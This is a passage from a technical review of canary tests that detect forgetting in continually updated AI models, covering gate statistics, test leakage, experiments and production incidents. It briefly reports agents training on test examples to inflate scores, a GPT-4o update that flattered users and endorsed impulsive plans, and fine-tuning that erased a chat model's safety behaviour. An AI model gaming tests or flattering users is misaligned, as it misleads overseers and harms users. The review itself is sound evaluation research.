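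They also developed two refinements that use the similarity between successive models. The first accounts for the overlap among updates tested since the last approval. In the second, the developer writes down a plan for future updates, and the test becomes more sensitive the more closely the actual updates resemble the plan.

In the first simulation, a developer used 50 updates to try to overfit a test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every approval was a mistake. Testing each update at the 10% level, with no correction, led to at least one inferior update being approved in 75% of runs. Reported AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) rose by at least 0.02, while real AUROC fell by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept wrong approvals to the intended 10%.

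A second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approved. The developer retrained a model as new data arrived and could submit up to 15 updates, all tested on the same 800 cases. On average, the Bonferroni correction approved 2 updates, recycling approved 4.5, and the two refinements approved 5 and 5.5. The final model had an AUROC of 0.80 with the best procedure and 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction. The procedures ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly. Those models predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead and were tested on 500 admissions.

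A canary gate could use the same procedure, which needs only a p-value for each update. Developers would approve an update if the test showed it was no more than, say, two points worse than the reference version. But each denied update uses up its share of the error allowance without restoring any of it, so a gate that denies many updates becomes steadily stricter. The guarantee also requires that developers see only the decision, so it no longer holds if they read the lost items after a failed update, which is often the quickest way to understand the failure.

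### When canary questions enter the training data

Leakage does more damage than selection because the model can memorise the answers. Fregonara and colleagues tested the extreme case by training models directly on their test data, and every type of model scored between 98.9% and 100%. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes versions of T5, an older language model, that were trained on test items and reached strong leaderboard scores but lacked matching general ability.

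Partial leakage can hide forgetting without producing a suspicious score. Suppose the model memorises 40 of the 200 canary questions, and its accuracy on the rest of the task falls from 90% to 85%. It still answers 176 of the canary questions correctly, or 88%. CUSUM then adds −0.33 to its running total each round, so it never raises an alarm.

Canary questions can leak into training data even when nobody means to train on them. Developers may draw replay examples from the same pool as the canary questions, or collect training data from logs that include evaluation rounds. They may also read the questions the model has begun to fail and write similar training examples to repair the damage. The repair may be worthwhile, but those questions can no longer show whether the rest of the ability has recovered.

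Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, treat a leakage-free test as a precondition for measuring forgetting. Developers can set the canary questions aside before building any replay data and search each new training set for copies of them. A search will miss many paraphrases, so it also helps to compare the canary score with the score on unseen questions. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents direct access to the test examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents often trained on them. The test score then kept rising while the score on unseen data stalled or fell. But a small leak is hard to spot by comparing scores. In the example with 40 memorised questions, the canary score before the loss would be only two points above the score on unseen questions.

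### When right answers become wrong

Some canary answers, such as tax rates, office holders and the current version of a program, change over time. Suppose the reference version answered ten such questions correctly, and all ten answers have changed since. If an update teaches the model the new facts, the model will appear to lose ten items and gain none. Its score will drop from 180 to 170, exactly the loss the developers fear. A model that never learned the new facts would still score 180.

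Developers can avoid much of this by putting a date in the question, such as the year of a tax rate, or by recording when each answer should be checked again. They should also check the answer key before counting a lost item as forgetting. But checking only lost items biases the comparison towards the new version, because it removes answer-key errors that count against that version and leaves those in its favour. Developers should therefore check a random sample of kept items in the same way.

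Dropping an outdated question from both versions' scores is usually better than correcting its answer. With a corrected key, the reference version would be marked wrong and the updated model right, so each new fact would count as a gained item and could cancel out a real loss.

### How to replace questions

Developers can replace questions on a schedule, keep a sealed reserve for occasional checks, or retire questions that have become exposed.

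| Policy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate questions on a schedule | Limits how long selection can favour any one question, and removes outdated answers | A steady supply of new labelled questions |
| Keep a sealed reserve | Reveals selection or leakage that nobody noticed | Labelled questions that add nothing to the weekly scores |
| Retire exposed questions | Removes questions that developers have read or trained on | Careful records of who has seen what |

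Kaggle contests keep a reserve of test examples sealed until the end. In the contest Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 test examples determined the public ranking during the contest and another 8,400 determined the final result. Canary monitoring has no end date, so the reserve has to be opened repeatedly, and each look makes it less useful. Opening it quarterly instead of weekly reduces the number of looks from 52 a year to four. Each look is about as likely to reveal a five-point loss as a single comparison on any other fresh set of the same size.

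Developers must not choose which questions to retire based on the model's results. If they retire only the questions that the model no longer answers correctly, the score goes back up and the loss disappears from the record. If they have read only those questions, they can also retire the same proportion of the questions that the model still answers correctly, chosen at random, or replace the whole set.

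A canary set also has to grow as the model acquires new abilities. *The Frontier Must Grow* recommends building a test suite for each release from questions held out when that release was trained. Each suite must be large enough for the gate's limit. With 40 questions, a 2% limit allows no net loss, because one answer is 2.5% of the total.

### How to link old and new questions

New questions may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, and a detector will register the difference as a change in the model. The difference in difficulty between two random sets of 200 questions has a standard error of three points. Replacing only 50 of the 200 typically moves the score by about 1.5 points.

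The remedy is to run the reference version on the new questions before using them. Its score becomes the new baseline, and the detector still measures the difference between the current version and the reference. The running total should carry over, because restarting it at zero would discard evidence of a loss that has already begun.

If the reference version is gone, the developers can run the current version on both sets and carry over its distance from the old baseline:

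new baseline = current score on new questions + (old baseline − current score on old questions)

Suppose the old baseline is 180, and the current version answers 174 of the old questions and 168 of the new ones correctly. It has dropped 6 below the old baseline, so the new baseline is 168 + 6 = 174, or 87%. Without this correction, the CUSUM evidence would jump from +0.60 to +3.37 in the week of the switch. With the corrected baseline and a feared accuracy of 82%, the evidence is +0.47, close to the earlier +0.60.

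This substitute carries over any bias in the old set. After ten weeks of the gate described earlier, the current version might score 186 on the old questions and 180 on the new ones. The formula would then set the new baseline at 174, which is six answers too low and would make the next real loss harder to detect. Using the reference version avoids this problem because nobody chose that version for its score on either set. If the current version matches the reference on the old questions but scores lower on the new ones, developers should check for selection or leakage before adjusting anything.

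## How have canary tests performed in models that keep learning?

In recent experiments, canary tests have stopped some harmful updates, but they have also blocked a lot of useful learning and missed losses that their questions did not cover. One badly calibrated test undid more than half of a model's updates even when every claim the model was learning from was true. A system that kept retesting old cases protected them better, but it is unclear whether it also protected new cases of the same kind.

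The evidence is thin and consists mostly of preprints from 2025 and 2026, usually with small models and few runs. Several are companies' reports on their own systems. Each system evaluated every new version separately and then kept it, scaled it down or rejected it. None of the experiments ran a change-point detector across updates, so the average run lengths and detection delays calculated for the running example remain untested in a neural network that keeps learning.

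### A test that could undo each update

Metales and Grabenheinrich, in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, ran the most direct experiment. They wanted a language model to learn facts from a stream of claims, some of them false, and built a canary test to undo any update that damaged older knowledge. They froze a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained an adapter, a small add-on, on claims that arrived in chunks of 16. A judge first removed the claims it classified as false. After training on the rest of a chunk, the system tested the updated adapter and either kept it or restored the previous version.

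The canary set held 200 facts that the original model knew and that no claim in the stream concerned. For each fact, the system measured how much the margin between the right answer and a particular wrong one had shrunk since the original model. It scored the facts in batches of 25 and applied a version of Wald's test after each batch:

evidence = (δ/σ²) × (total margin lost − n × (μ₀ + δ/2))

Here n is the number of facts scored so far, μ₀ is the average loss of margin that counts as normal, δ is the extra loss that counts as harm, and σ² is the variance of the losses. The system undid the chunk if the evidence reached 2.77 and kept it if the evidence fell to −1.56. If it scored all 200 facts without reaching either limit, it undid the chunk when the evidence was positive. In theory, these limits give a 5% chance of undoing a harmless chunk and a 20% chance of keeping a harmful one. Metales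 and Grabenheinrich do not claim those error rates, because they kept re-estimating the variance and had only 200 facts.

The first version of the test undid a chunk whenever the model's loss on the old answers rose by more than 0.05, which left almost no room for normal drift. It undid more than half of the chunks even when the stream contained no false claims. When 30% of the claims were false and a perfect judge removed them all, the model learned 49% of the new facts with this test and 86% without it. It kept 98% of 400 other old facts in both cases, so undoing the chunks had no measurable benefit.

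Metales and Grabenheinrich then calibrated the test on clean learning, with no false claims and the test switched off. The average loss of margin in these runs ranged from −0.72 to +0.78 natural-log units per token. For a one-token answer, a loss of 0.78 cuts the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by more than half. Yet the model still kept 97% to 98% of the held-out old facts, so the updates added noise to the margins but changed few answers. They set μ₀ to the 95th percentile of the clean values, 0.446, and δ to their standard deviation, 0.203. With these settings, an average loss above about 0.55 counted as evidence of harm.

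The calibrated test was tried with simulated judges that made a fixed share of mistakes and so let some false claims through. The table gives averages over three runs, each with about 72 chunks.

| Judge's accuracy | Chunks undone | New facts learned without the test | New facts learned with the test | False share of learned claims without the test | False share of learned claims with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
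| 60% | 26.3 | 60% | 46% | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 67% | 40% | 15.3% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 71% | 63% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 80% | 79% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Calibration greatly reduced the number of needless reversals. With the most accurate judge, the test undid only two chunks in 72 and barely reduced learning. With weaker judges, it undid many more, but false claims still made up the same share of what the model learned. Each undone chunk contained both true and false claims, and the test discarded them all. With the 70% judge, the share of false claims that the model later asserted fell from 31% to 20%, but the share of new facts it learned fell by a larger proportion. Metales and Grabenheinrich point out that a lower learning rate would have had the same effect.

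The test could not single out the false claims because its questions were about other facts. A false claim about a known fact makes the model lose one right answer, which is a small case of forgetting, but it barely changes the answers to 200 unrelated questions. Metales and Grabenheinrich built the test as their main safety check and call the result a disappointment. They suggest that questions closely related to each incoming claim might work better, but did not try this.

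The 70% judge led to more undone chunks than the 60% judge, although it let fewer false claims through. This may be chance, since each judge had only three runs. It may also be because the test measures drift from the original model, so the drift measured for each chunk includes drift from chunks already accepted. A gate with a fixed reference can therefore reject a harmless update because of drift from earlier updates.

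The experiment is better evidence about false alarms than about the ability to detect forgetting, because the model forgot little when a good judge removed false claims. It forgot more with no judge, keeping 93% of the old facts without the canary test and 92% with it, although those two systems also differed in other ways.

### Scaling updates down instead of undoing them

A gate can also shrink an update until the damage it does is acceptable. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. In each of 12 runs, the model learned eight pieces of factual text in turn through small adapters, and questions about the earlier pieces served as the canary set. If an update exceeded a set limit, the system looked for the largest fraction of it, down to a tenth, that stayed within the limit, and rejected the update if there was none.

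Hoy and Celik compared three measures of damage, each with two limits: the share of right answers lost, the model's loss of confidence in its own answers, and the KL divergence between versions. The table shows the total decisions across 84 updates, excluding the first update in each run. The last column compares final accuracy on all eight pieces with the original model's accuracy.

| Measure and limit | Accepted whole | Scaled down | Rejected | Average change in accuracy (points) |
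|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost, 10% | 51 | 33 | 0 | +4.1 |
| Right answers lost, 7% | 43 | 41 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits per token | 34 | 50 | 0 | +2.7 |
| Confidence, 0.06 bits per token | 23 | 59 | 2 | +1.8 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits per token | 60 | 15 | 9 | +1.9 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 bits per token | 42 | 25 | 17 | −2.5 |

Gating on right answers gave the best results, while the stricter KL gate left the model worse than if it had learned nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that divergence detects change better than it detects forgetting. Hoy and Celik report a cumulative improvement of 40% for the best result, but that figure sums the changes on eight pieces of text, for an average gain of five points.

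The ranking of the gates is uncertain because, with only 12 runs, each average has a standard error of roughly two to three points, as large as most of the differences. The unchanged original model's average also moved between 32.0% and 33.7% across the six sets of runs, presumably because its answers or another model's grading of them varied. The main results use the better of the two limits for each measure, so each one looks slightly better than it should.

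A larger problem is that the published tables include no run without a gate, so they show how often each gate intervened but not how much forgetting it prevented. The canary sets also started small, with the questions about a single piece of text. With fewer than 15 questions, losing one correct answer is enough to exceed a 7% limit.

Metales and Grabenheinrich tested a simplified gate of this kind, which undid any chunk that lowered the score on their 200 questions by more than two points but did not scale updates down. With 30% false claims and no judge, the model learned 17% of the new facts and kept 90% of the old ones, compared with 19% and 92% without a gate. When half the claims were false, the gate undid 94 of 100 chunks. These results show that an all-or-nothing rule can stop learning almost completely. They are not direct evidence against STABLE, which hardly ever rejected an update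 when it measured right answers.

### The cost of protecting the worst case

*Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) proposed a stricter gate. The system blends the old and new parameters in steps of 5% and, at each step, measures the KL divergence from the old version on every canary example. It then applies the largest share of the update that keeps every example within the limit. The examples need no labels. STABLE's faster search assumes that a larger share of an update always does more damage. Testing every step avoids this assumption, which Ariq and Shahid prove is true for a simple linear classifier but not for adapters in general.

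The test of the gate used phone sensor data from people performing six activities, such as walking or sitting. A linear classifier learned from five groups of people in turn, and each group supplied up to 256 canary examples for later checks. The table gives averages over three runs. Accuracy is the final average over all five groups, and forgetting is the average drop from each group's best score.

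| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No updates after the first group | 84.4% | 0.00 |
| Gate with a limit of 0.02 | 86.2% | 0.02 |
| Gate with a limit of 0.05 | 88.5% | 0.00 |
| Ordinary updates | 93.0% | 1.01 |
| Updates with replay of old examples | 93.2% | 0.85 |

The 0.05 gate reduced forgetting by one point but lowered final accuracy by 4.6 points. Ordinary updates raised accuracy by 8.6 points over the model that stopped learning, and the gate kept slightly less than half of that gain. Final accuracy includes the older groups, so it already counts the benefit of forgetting less, and the gate made the classifier worse overall. The gate would be worth using only if a loss on an old group mattered much more than a failure to learn a new one. The model that stopped learning had no forgetting despite its lower accuracy, which is why Ariq and Shahid insist on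 reading forgetting and final accuracy together.

The gate is so strict because a single example can block an update. If the probability of the right answer falls from 90% in the old version to 78% in the new one, with the remaining probability on a single alternative, the divergence is already 0.05, even though the model still answers correctly. With more than a thousand examples, at least one is likely to change this much even in a useful update.

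The advantage of checking the worst example is that Ariq and Shahid can state what it would take to extend the result to cases that nobody tested:

largest divergence on any protected case ≤ ε + L × ρ

Here ε is the gate's limit, ρ is the greatest distance from a protected case to its nearest canary example, and L is the fastest rate at which divergence can change with distance. The experiment did not estimate L or ρ, so developers would have to check the bound rather than treat it as a proven guarantee. The bound also covers only one update at a time, so Ariq and Shahid recommend a cumulative limit and regular comparisons with a stable reference version.

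### Checks on old cases in a production system

The nearest thing to an operator's account comes from BMO, a Canadian bank. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank maintains an AI agent that audits financial documents in mortgage applications. The system updates the agent's written instructions, not the model's parameters. The agent can still forget, in that a new instruction can break a case that an earlier one had fixed.

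ESCROW sorts cases into three categories, which are routine cases, cases where the agent invented facts, and unusual cases that the bank's policies did not cover. A candidate set of instructions must score at least 95% of the starting score in every category. In one experiment, this requirement rejected four of nine candidates, each of which had gained in one category by losing in another. A check on the average alone would have accepted them, since all four had beaten an existing version on both overall accuracy and cost.

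It is less clear whether rejecting these candidates improved the final system. The final version passed 76.2% of 210 unseen cases with the 5% tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and 74.3% with no floor, and each figure is uncertain by about six points either way. There were only 40 current cases, or about 13 per category, so a single case made up nearly 8% of a category's score. Some candidates may have been rejected by chance. The pass rate also counts a case as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent could become considerably less reliable without much change in its score.

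The stronger evidence comes from a test of repeated updates. Shu and colleagues took four successive 15-day periods of feedback from the live system, with 210 cases in each, and replayed them through two copies of the system. Only one copy kept a growing pool of cases it had already solved and retested a sample of them at every update. On all the cases seen so far, the pass rate of the copy without the pool fell from 85.7% to 70% over four rounds, while the other copy's stayed near 84%. The final difference was 13.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 18.

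Both copies did about equally well on each period's new cases, so there was no sign that protecting old cases held back new learning. The trade-off was much better than in the experiments with false claims or sensor data. One likely reason is that the pool contained the cases that earlier updates had repaired, which later updates were most likely to break.

However, the system also showed some of the old cases to the model that rewrote the instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of testing on old cases from that of training on them, loosely speaking. On 210 cases that neither copy had seen, the pool's advantage was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −4 to +10. The pool clearly protected the cases it contained, but it is uncertain from this result how much it protected the wider ability.

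### Limits on lost answers

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that retrains small models to fix their mistakes. By default, it accepts a new version only if that version scores at least 96% on the known failures and loses no more than two previously correct answers on a separate canary set. It then repeats the check for lost answers on the previous version's evaluation set. If a new version scores worse than the last, the system returns to the previous data and settings. Every version is trained from the same original model, so restoring an old data set also removes what the later data taught.

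In one case, a model that sorted customer requests scored 99.3%, and its next version scored 98.5%. The system restored the earlier version, as intended under its rule. But a 0.8-point drop is only four answers in 500, so the rejected version may have been just as good.

Atreja and colleagues set the limit as a fixed number of lost answers because a percentage would allow more losses on a larger set. But a fixed limit makes harmless updates much more likely to fail on a larger set. Suppose a harmless update typically turns two of the running example's 200 answers from right to wrong and another two from wrong to right. About a third of such updates will lose three or more answers and fail. With 2,000 questions and the same rates of change, a typical update will lose 20 answers, and almost all updates will fail.

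Losses of one or two answers a round can still add up if earlier evaluation sets drop out of the comparison, although Atreja and colleagues expect the check on the preceding set to stop performance from ever falling.

Atreja and colleagues tested the system on seven tasks, using artificial usage records in which a growing share of the examples would teach the model something wrong. The system's models improved at every task, while models retrained on all the examples usually got worse. On trivia questions, the system's model finished at 76.1% and the model retrained on everything at 33.1%. The canary test probably accounts for little of this difference, because the system also filtered out the bad examples before training. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that the system's scores could not fall in these tests, because it was designed to keep the old version whenever a new one did worse.

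### What an overall average can hide

Developers of larger models have also begun to track old abilities during retraining. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that Thomson Reuters built a low-cost set of tests for retained knowledge while adapting the open model Qwen3.5-397B to legal, tax and news work. The company also worked on Snowdon, a version of the same model retrained to change its values. The table compares some of the final scores, in percent.

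| Test | Original model | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness (a safety test) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Snowdon's average rose slightly, which hid losses of 24.5 points on robustness and 14.3 on legal agent tasks. Thomson recovered much of the robustness and gained on legal work, but it ended four points below the original model on coding and about six below it on robustness. The report's claim that the method almost completely eliminates forgetting is therefore too strong for Thomson. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, and the developers may consider them acceptable given the gains elsewhere.

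*CapTrack* (2026) separates scores more systematically, grouping tests by what a model knows, how it behaves and how reliably it carries out tasks, because general-knowledge tests can miss changes that users notice. It found that scores in these groups changed differently after further training, and that a single average hid the differences.

### Agents whose runs vary

An AI agent that uses tools over many steps may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of whether an update has made it worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes testing each task repeatedly and giving one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole Wilson interval for its success rate lies at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval lies below it; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

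If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, even though the observed rate is 90%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the same rate, the agent narrowly passes. Allowing an inconclusive verdict, as well as pass and fail, is useful for a canary gate because it separates evidence that nothing is wrong from a lack of evidence either way. Developers must still decide whether to release a version with an inconclusive result.

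Repeated runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15. AgentAssay can use Wald's test to reduce the number of runs. Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction in an evaluation with five models, three kinds of task and 7,605 runs in total, compared with about half in the running example. Wald's test saves the most runs when an agent's success rate is far from the boundary between passing and failing, so developers should not expect the same reduction when testing for a small drop in success rate.

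AgentAssay can also compare an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. Bhardwaj reports that this comparison detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. As with KL divergence, a change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss, because an agent that finds a shorter route to the right answer would also look different. These results come from a technical report by a single author.

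AgentAssay tests one version at a time, so it does not accumulate evidence across updates. Bhardwaj mentions another tool, agentrial, that runs agents repeatedly and includes a CUSUM to detect gradual change. He lists no published paper for it, so its false-alarm rate and detection delay are hard to judge.

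## After an alarm, how can a lost ability be told from other causes?

Developers can tell a lost ability from other causes by repeating the test and changing one thing at a time. The model has probably lost the ability if the drop in score persists on a second run, affects the new version but not the reference version, and also appears on fresh questions. Brief retraining can then help show whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely fails to use it.

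### The order of checks

Developers should first rerun the version that raised the alarm, with the same questions and settings. If the model samples its answers, a second run shows how much of the fall in score came from random sampling. If it always gives its most probable answer, the second run should match the first, and any difference suggests that the equipment affected the score. One good rerun doesn't cancel a CUSUM alarm, because the alarm is based on several rounds. In the earlier invented CUSUM example, a threshold of 4.61 produced an alarm in round 7 using scores from rounds 5, 6 and 7, so all three versions would need a rerun.

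The next step is to run the reference version under today's conditions, with the same prompts, grader, decoding settings and servers as the new version. Suppose the reference version scored 180 when the developers stored it, and the new version scores 170. If the reference version now also scores 170, the test conditions have probably changed. If it still scores 180, the cause lies in the new version or in how the servers run it. Developers can check the grader without running any model by regrading the reference version's stored answers. They should also check that the answer key is still right.

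If neither rerun explains the fall, developers can compare both versions on the sealed reserve to see whether the loss extends beyond the canary questions. This check comes third because each use of the reserve makes it less useful. A comparison on 200 questions misses nearly a quarter of losses of the size developers fear. So if a loss and a false alarm seemed equally likely beforehand, a comparison that finds no loss still leaves about a 20% probability of one.

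Once the loss looks real, developers can search the stored versions for the update that caused it. The quickest method is to test the middle version and continue in whichever half contains the drop. With 32 possible updates, five comparisons are enough if the loss was lasting and every comparison is right. If each comparison has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five will be right only 59% of the time. A safer method is to use the detector's record to narrow the search to a few versions, then test each on as many questions as possible.

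### When did the scores fall?

CUSUM dates a change to just after the last round in which its running total was zero. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) derives this date from the sum of the evidence without restarts. The most likely date is the point where that sum is lowest, and CUSUM's total returns to zero whenever the sum reaches a new low. In the invented run, the total was last zero in round 4, so the estimate correctly places the damage at the update just before round 5.

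The date of the loss is still uncertain. If every update was equally likely beforehand to have caused it, then given the seven scores up to the alarm, the probability is 66% for the update just before round 5, 19% for the one just before round 4, and 15% for all other possibilities combined. When the questions are fresh each week and the score falls suddenly to 85%, the last zero identifies the right update about two times in three and is within one week of it about nine times in ten.

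Small losses are much harder to date. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) notes that the accuracy of the estimated date depends mainly on the size of the change. If the model in the running example falls only to 88%, the total keeps returning to zero during the long wait for an alarm, so the last zero will usually come long after the harmful update.

Developers can also easily overestimate the size of the loss, because an alarm is more likely when scores are low by chance. An alarm three rounds after the last zero requires at least 85 errors in 600 answers, so the measured accuracy is at most 85.8% even if the model's real accuracy is 88%. Developers should therefore measure the loss on fresh questions.

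*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) gives a range of possible dates for the change instead of a single one. Its method works with any detector and accounts for the data ending at an alarm. If the alarm comes after a real change, the range contains the true date with a chosen probability, such as 95%. One version of the method requires the exact distribution of healthy scores, which is seldom known for a canary set.

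Records of individual questions can date a loss more directly. If the model always gives its most probable answer, developers can look up which version first got each lost question wrong. If eight of ten losses first appeared in one update, that would point to the update, while one or two new losses a week would suggest a gradual decline.

### Which result identifies which cause?

| Cause of the fall | Result that identifies it |
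|---|---|
| Random decoding | The score recovers when the same version answers again |
| Changed prompt or decoding setting | The reference version falls too, and both versions recover under the old setting |
| Changed grader | The reference version's stored answers get lower marks than before |
| Serving fault | The same weights score normally on another server |
| Changed answer format | People find right answers among those the grader rejected |
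| Unlucky canary questions | The reserve shows no fall |
| Real loss | The fall survives all the other checks |

A serving fault is an error in the hardware or software that runs the model. It leaves the model's weights (its learned parameters) unchanged, but it can be mistaken for other causes. A fault on every server also lowers the reference version's score, as a changed prompt would. If only a few servers are affected, the score may recover on a second run, as it may when random decoding caused the drop. Developers should therefore record which server handled each canary question and keep a separate, simple installation on which they can run both the reference and updated versions.

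When an update changes a model's answer format, developers have to decide what counts as a loss. Suppose the new version makes 30 errors, but human reviewers find that ten of them contain the right answer, written as a sentence instead of the single letter the grader required. The model still has the ability, and a more tolerant grader would restore its score to 180. But if a customer's software also accepts only a single letter, those ten answers will fail there too. Developers also need to regrade the reference version with the more tolerant grader, because its score may rise.

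### Incidents that routine tests missed

Two incidents in 2025 show that a model's behaviour can get worse without routine tests clearly showing it. In one, the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving faults that affected its Claude models in August and September. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic on 29 August made the problem worse, and 16% of requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour on 31 August.

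The second fault sometimes gave high probabilities to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third came from a compiler (software that translates programs into machine instructions) and could discard the most probable next word. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic found that its evaluations had not captured the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Even if every answer misrouted by the first fault had been wrong, a canary score of 90% would initially have fallen by only 0.7 points. User reports prompted the investigation, but these were also hard to interpret because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems. Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously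 on the systems that serve its users.

The other incident began with a real change to the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The update had generally done well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgement.

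By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's sycophantic behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. This resembles silent forgetting, since the update weakened a restraint in the older version. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy itself, which it has since begun to add, because a larger canary set for mathematics or coding would not have helped.

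In a later case, both the weights and the main serving system were sound. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in its coding product. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new system prompt limited the length of the model's messages. The API was unaffected, so a canary set run through it would have shown no loss. Canary questions should therefore also go through the product that people use.

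The new system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed its lines one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Developers should expect a changed prompt to cause similar drops in different versions, and running the reference version under current conditions is meant to reveal such a drop.

Some investigations find no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on complaints about OpenAI's coding agent. The team tested each type of hardware, successive versions of the program, and two months of prompt changes. It found slightly worse results on some older machines and a sampling fault in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no large fault that explained a steady decline. Performance also fell each time the agent summarised a long conversation to save space, which happened in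 more sessions over time. A change in how people use a product can therefore make it seem worse even if its canary score stays level.

### Lost knowledge or lost access?

A model can fail a question while its parameters still hold the answer. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting. They trained a language model on descriptions of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

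To find out whether the model still held the facts, Zheng and colleagues took versions saved throughout this training, retrained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final version. The retraining questions did not contain the facts in the test, so the model must have retained nearly all of those facts.

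This experiment works well for separate facts, because learning one person's birthday does not reveal another's. It is less conclusive for a general skill, because a model that can classify reviews again after retraining on 500 of them may have learned the skill from scratch. To check, developers can train a comparable model that never had the skill on the same 500 examples. If the updated model learns much faster than the comparison model, some of the old ability probably survived.

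In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a chat model on ten examples that gave it a fully obedient identity, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals restored the score to about 99%. This suggests that the original safety training had survived. But the retraining might also have taught the model to refuse harmless requests, which a test with only harmful requests would not reveal.

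*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden facts can return without any old examples. The researchers trained a small network on two groups of invented people whose answers came from separate lists, then on new people whose answers came from only the second list. As the network learned the new facts, its recall of the first group collapsed and partly recovered, then slowly declined. Early training on the new people had pushed the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. Subtracting this shared shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

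Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 language model on two kinds of new facts. After training on invented people, the model's recall of old facts fell and then recovered. After training on real products, it kept falling. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A steady fall in canary scores can therefore be mostly a loss of access to facts the model still stores. Developers who have the weights could use this edit as a diagnostic test without collecting retraining examples, although the evidence so far comes from only one pretrained model. The edit also reduces recall of the new facts, so it is less suitable as a repair.

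*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a simpler test, which measures how far a model's internal representations have moved. It classes a large movement as true forgetting, and a small movement with poor performance as spurious forgetting. The shared shift that Palit and colleagues found moved the representations a long way but left the facts recoverable, so relying on distance alone could lead developers to treat knowledge the model still holds as lost.

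Users get the same wrong answers whether a model has lost facts or only lost access to them. The distinction matters mainly for repair, since restoring access may take only a little retraining, while lost facts have to be taught again.

### What can users of an API test?

Many people can use a model only through an API, a programming interface that returns answers but gives no access to the weights. They usually cannot run an old version once the provider withdraws it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to test whether the model behind an API has changed.

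The method uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely. To find them, users send many short random prompts three times each at the minimum temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then send each of these prompts 50 times and record how often each answer appears. Even a tiny change in the model can make one answer dominate.

Later checks need only three answers to each of five prompts. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, so the method averages the results over all five prompts. In tests on nine open models with deliberate changes, Chauvin and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.90, at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks. They reached 0.87 even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found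 lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

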